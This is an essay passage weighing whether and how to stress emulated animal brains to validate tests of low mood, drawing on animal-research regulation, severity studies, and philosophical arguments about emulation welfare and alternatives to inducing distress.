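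The measured burden of a stress procedure can differ from what people expect. Mallien, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Severity Assessment of Genetic, Stress-Based, and Pharmacological Mouse Models of Depression*, confined 20 mice in narrow tubes for an hour a day and gave another 20 the stress hormone corticosterone in their drinking water. The hormone harmed the mice's general condition more. Two females declined so far that the team killed them and ended both treatments after 18 days instead of 21. Restraint hardly affected how much the mice burrowed, yet it lowered their preference for saccharin more than the hormone did. The team concludes that experimenters should prefer restraint, as the least severe option that still produces the effect.

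The comparison has two weaknesses. One measure was corticosterone breakdown products in the feces, which rise automatically when a mouse drinks corticosterone. And if saccharin preference reflects mood, the restrained mice may have been worse off than their burrowing suggested. A laboratory needs a valid measure of how bad the animals feel before it can choose the mildest way to cause anhedonia.

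Emulations could also be under chronic stress that nobody planned. Rats are social, and an emulated rat that is kept alone and run at high speed could go years of simulated time without company in a single weekend.

### Severity classes and the law

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) governs animal experiments in the member states. Its *Annex VIII Severity Classification of Procedures* sorts experiments by the worst effects that an individual animal is likely to experience:

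- "Mild" covers short-term mild pain, suffering or distress.
- "Moderate" covers short-term moderate distress or long-lasting mild distress.
- "Severe" covers severe distress or long-lasting moderate distress.

A fourth class covers experiments under general anesthesia from which the animal never wakes. The annex classes inescapable electric shock, such as that used to produce learned helplessness, as severe. Forced swimming is also severe if it continues until exhaustion. Unpleasant events that the animal can avoid are mild if they are brief and cause little distress, which would probably include the air puffs in a judgment bias test. Withholding food from adult rats is mild for less than 24 hours and moderate for 48 hours. The annex doesn't list chronic mild stress by name, but under its definitions weeks of mild distress count as moderate and weeks of moderate distress count as severe.

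The annex also leaves out the ordinary forced swim test, which ends after a set time. Becker, Mallien and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat*, tried to measure its burden. They put rats through the usual two-day procedure and tracked their body temperature, stress hormones, burrowing, nests and saccharin preference. Only a drop in body temperature appeared in all the rats, so they propose classing the test as "moderate". But Norecopa's *Aversive learning, conditioned avoidance behaviour and conflict tests* shows that Swiss regulators put the standard swim test in their highest class, together with chronic social defeat.

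Mallien and colleagues also question the "severe" label for helplessness, because the state is temporary, and say that the EU classes are based on authority rather than evidence. Their objection is fair when applied to the passivity. But the annex classifies procedures by their worst effect on the animal, and the shocks themselves may be bad enough to justify the label however quickly the rat recovers.

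The European Union's current directive on animal experiments covers live vertebrates other than humans, and live cephalopods such as octopuses. Britain's main law has a similar scope. These laws therefore protect a rat until it dies for the scan, but they don't protect its emulation. The directive also requires scientists to use methods without live animals wherever possible, so a regulator could well welcome a stressed emulation as a replacement for a stressed rat.

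Jung and colleagues (2024), cited in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), simulated brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on people, have no limitations. That is reasonable to say about a simplified network, but it would be dangerous to think the same way about a faithful emulation, which, as Gizmodo points out, would have no representative on any ethics committee.

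### Whether anyone should distress an emulation

BioEdge reports that Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. The best reason is that being needlessly harsh with something that feels could mean weeks of misery, which is worse than losing some data and computing time by being needlessly gentle with software. Operators can also follow this rule now, without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may be too painful for its emulation.

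Ethics committees approve some experiments that stress rats, so a rule that emulated rats be treated like living ones would sometimes allow the same experiments on emulations. But an emulation may be worse off than a rat under the same treatment, because a modeling fault, for example, could leave it unable to recover. The standard of care for living rats is therefore a minimum for emulated ones.

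The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would stop the work much earlier. He proposes a worldwide ban, at first until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. We don't know which systems can suffer, software is easy to copy in huge numbers, and we can't end suffering that we fail to detect. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) repeats his warning of a "suffering explosion" and adds that it might involve forms of suffering that humans can't comprehend.

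The problem of validation strengthens his case for a ban, because whoever builds the first faithful rat emulation will have no validated test of its mood and may be able to get one only by making emulations miserable. But a ban could block research that would show what suffering depends on, prevent emulated animals from having good lives, and keep living animals in experiments that emulations might have replaced. It would also do nothing for any emulations that already exist.

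A third position allows limited harm if it prevents greater harm. Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia have proposed six principles for animal research. The principles require, among other things, that no alternative method exist, that the benefit be large enough to justify the harm, and that the harm stay below an upper limit. Savulescu develops them further in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*. He adds a "reincarnation test", in which you consider what rules you would choose if you might come back as either a human or a laboratory animal.

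An experiment can prevent more suffering than it causes. Suppose 20 emulations each spend 42 days under stress, 840 days in total, and the improved test then protects 1,000 others. Without the improved test, 50 of the 1,000 would each fall into a low mood for 60 days. With it, each low mood would last only 20 days. The experiment would cause 840 days of stress and prevent 2,000 days of low mood. If you didn't know which of the 1,020 emulations you would be, you could expect 1.8 days of stress or low mood with the experiment and 2.9 without it. But if the chance of improving the test that much is below 42 percent, the experiment can be expected to cause more days of suffering than it prevents. With only 100 emulations to protect, it would prevent at most 200 days of low mood, so it wouldn't be justified even if it were certain to succeed.

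Bradley and Saad are suspicious of appeals to a greater good, because people have often used them to justify atrocities against outsiders. They imagine an emulated woman, Emma, whose makers subject her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals stay acceptable. Her makers could argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise develop the technology first. If every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they claim to fear. The validation experiment is easier to defend than Emma's treatment, because other emulations would benefit from it. But the laboratory would also benefit, and would itself estimate the chance of success.

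The operator could give the emulation a good life afterward, but that may not make up for the stress. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. It is less clear that a rat can be wronged in this way, and a good life after the experiment is surely better for it than deletion. But a good life for one emulation doesn't compensate another that the operator has already deleted.

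Other writers doubt that emulations would feel anything. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) summarizes Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation calculates the results of these conversions without carrying them out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

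If they are right, stressing an emulated rat is no worse than running a weather forecast. Most of us can't be certain of that, but a low probability that emulations feel affects the decision less than one might expect. If the probability is 5 percent, the expected harm of the experiment falls from 840 days to 42, and the expected benefit falls from 2,000 days to 100. The ratio of benefit to harm stays the same, because emulations both bear the harm and receive the benefit. Doubt matters much more when the benefit goes to someone who can certainly feel. If stressing emulated rats would spare living rats or help depressed people, a low chance that emulations suffer is a good argument for using them.

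Chomanski thinks that the answer depends less on an individual's ethics than on the institutions around them. He imagines a genie who offers a man the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child, with a hidden device that gives the man complete control over the child's moods and life. He thinks accepting would be fine if everyone reliably acted justly, but wrong if people were cruel. Actual people are somewhere in between, so it matters what stops them from abusing such power. Chomanski favors several competing institutions over one central authority, partly because a being is less vulnerable when more than one independent party can give it what it needs.

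This suggests that organizations outside the laboratory should be able to halt a stress experiment and take over the care of the emulation. Competition alone would protect emulations poorly. Bradley and Saad point out that many people buy the cheaper meat even when the animals suffered more, and an emulated rat can't move to a kinder laboratory. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, is developing an ethics framework for the field.

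### Virtual painkillers and edited-out distress

According to Live Science, Sandberg has suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. This makes sense for experiments unrelated to distress, but it is much less useful for validating tests of lasting negative mood.

A painkiller would do little to relieve chronic mild stress, because damp bedding and unpredictable lights cause hardly any pain. It could make inescapable shock painless, but then the shock would not make the rat helpless. Some painkillers would also distort the results. Opioids, for example, can strengthen a rat's positive reactions to sugar. A drug or edit that blocked the low mood itself would give the operator another contented emulation instead of a positive control.

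Editing may also remove the signs of distress but not the distress itself. A zebrafish emulation without astroglia keeps swimming when its efforts fail, but its norepinephrine neurons still respond to every failure. Bradley and Saad observe that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. They doubt that anyone could disable an emulation's pain system without harming its ability to function. They also consider monitoring an emulation's states and steering it away from bad ones, but this requires knowing which states are bad. Existing neuroscience might not help identify them in a human emulation far outside the normal range.

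Savulescu discusses genetically modified animals and thinks it is worse to take away an existing animal's capacity for pain than to create an animal that never had it, because only the first makes a particular animal's life go worse. One of his reasons is that an animal without pain injures itself. This is less of a worry in a virtual cage, where the operator can prevent injuries. His other reason is that such animals would be easier to keep in crowded conditions. This still applies to emulations, since an operator who believes that an emulation can't suffer will probably take less care of it.

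The one good use of edited emulations is to find false positives. The operator can silence the circuits thought to sustain low mood in one copy and expose only that copy to a few days of mild stress. If its sucrose preference still falls, something other than low mood must be lowering it, perhaps weight loss or fatigue. This experiment can't show that the test detects low mood, and the copy may still suffer if the edit misses some of the circuits involved.

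### Alternatives to inducing distress

**Improving conditions.** The operator can start with emulated rats in ordinary virtual cages, give half of them shelters, nesting material and company, and give the other half the same a few emulated weeks later. No rat ends up worse off than it began. If the test works, the first group should score better than the second until the second group gets the same improvements.

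A clear difference would show that the test responds to something about the conditions that is probably good for the rats, but not that it can detect a fall in mood well below the ordinary level. A rat that already has a 90 percent preference for sucrose also can't score much higher. The effect may be small too. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a typical size for better housing in judgment bias tests, takes about 175 emulations per group. Comparing each emulation with its own earlier scores should require fewer, if those scores are stable.

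In a laboratory that runs many emulations, some will probably end up in a poor state by accident, for example because they have lived alone or because their actions had no effect on their surroundings. The operator can correct the cause and see whether the test scores recover. Recovery in several tests that make different demands would be good evidence that the poor scores had a common cause, especially if they had been stable for weeks beforehand.

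If a treatment improves an emulation's score, that wouldn't prove that low mood caused the poor score. Ketamine made even unstressed zebrafish larvae persist longer, so a treatment can improve a score without relieving anything. The operator also has to wait for emulations to score poorly without being deliberately stressed, and should not delay helping them just to get better data.

Operators could scan the brains of rodents that laboratories have already stressed for depression research. Many of these animals die at the end of the study, and scanning their brains would add no stress to their lives, provided that the study would have gone ahead anyway. If a rat had lost interest in sugar just before the scan and its emulation also showed little interest, while emulations of unstressed rats showed normal interest, the operator would have something close to a true positive control.

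Much depends on whether the scan captures the mood. Some effects of stress are structural. *Disrupted synapses* describes shrunken dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, in the prefrontal cortex of rodents after repeated restraint. *Cortical-Subcortical Interactions in Depression* links rats' failure to escape with persistent changes in the hippocampus. But helplessness also depends on receptors in the raphe that recover within days, and *Animal Models of Depression* notes that the effects of restraint tend to subside. The animal would therefore have to be scanned soon after the stress, and the scan would have to record receptors as well as wiring.

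An emulation of a rat that was chronically stressed before its scan may be miserable from the start, even if nobody stresses it again. The operator can limit this by using only short tests, such as taste reactions, or judgment bias tests if the rat learned the task before the scan. The operator can then give the emulation good conditions and see whether it recovers. This method can show that a test detects a low mood carried over from life, but not that the emulation could develop one from its experiences after the scan.

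Researchers could find patterns of brain activity that distinguish stressed from unstressed live animals, then look for those patterns in an emulation that nobody has stressed. Small animals are the best candidates. Koene writes in *From Structure to Self* (2025) that current techniques can record from every neuron in roundworms, zebrafish larvae and fly larvae. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording that covered every neuron, so Koene seems to be describing what the techniques could do.

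If an emulation's activity matched that of unstressed fish, that would be some evidence that it was well. But the emulation might express a low mood through a different pattern, and recordings from living fish can't rule that out. Unless suitable recordings already exist, researchers would also have to stress living fish to make them. Forcing the emulation's neurons to follow the stressed pattern would test the readout more directly, but it would be another way of inducing the mood.

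If an operator induces stress, the experiment can end as soon as the test scores change. Six weeks may not be necessary, since *Neurobiology of resilience in depression* reports that six days of chronic mild stress is enough to reveal differences between males and females. But frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate per check, 14 daily checks would stop the experiment by chance about half the time, even if the emulation's mood never changed. Lowering the rate to about 0.4 percent per check brings the overall chance of a false alarm down to about 5 percent, but the experiment then takes longer to detect a real change.

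A worse flaw is that if the test can't detect low mood, it will never give the operator a reason to stop, so the emulation suffers longest when the test is bad. The operator therefore needs a fixed time limit and several other measures, any of which is enough to end the experiment. Even a successful result would only show that the test responds to a small shift after a few days of stress, not how it behaves in a deep or long-lasting low mood, which may look different.

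Inducing six weeks of stress before trying these alternatives would fail Beauchamp and DeGrazia's requirement that no other method be available. The operator should begin with better conditions and relief, then briefly run emulations made from animals that were already stressed. The case for inducing stress would be stronger if all of these methods had failed to show how sensitive the test is and the welfare of thousands of emulations depended on knowing this. Even then, it would justify only a few days of mild stress, with a time limit that people outside the laboratory had set in advance.
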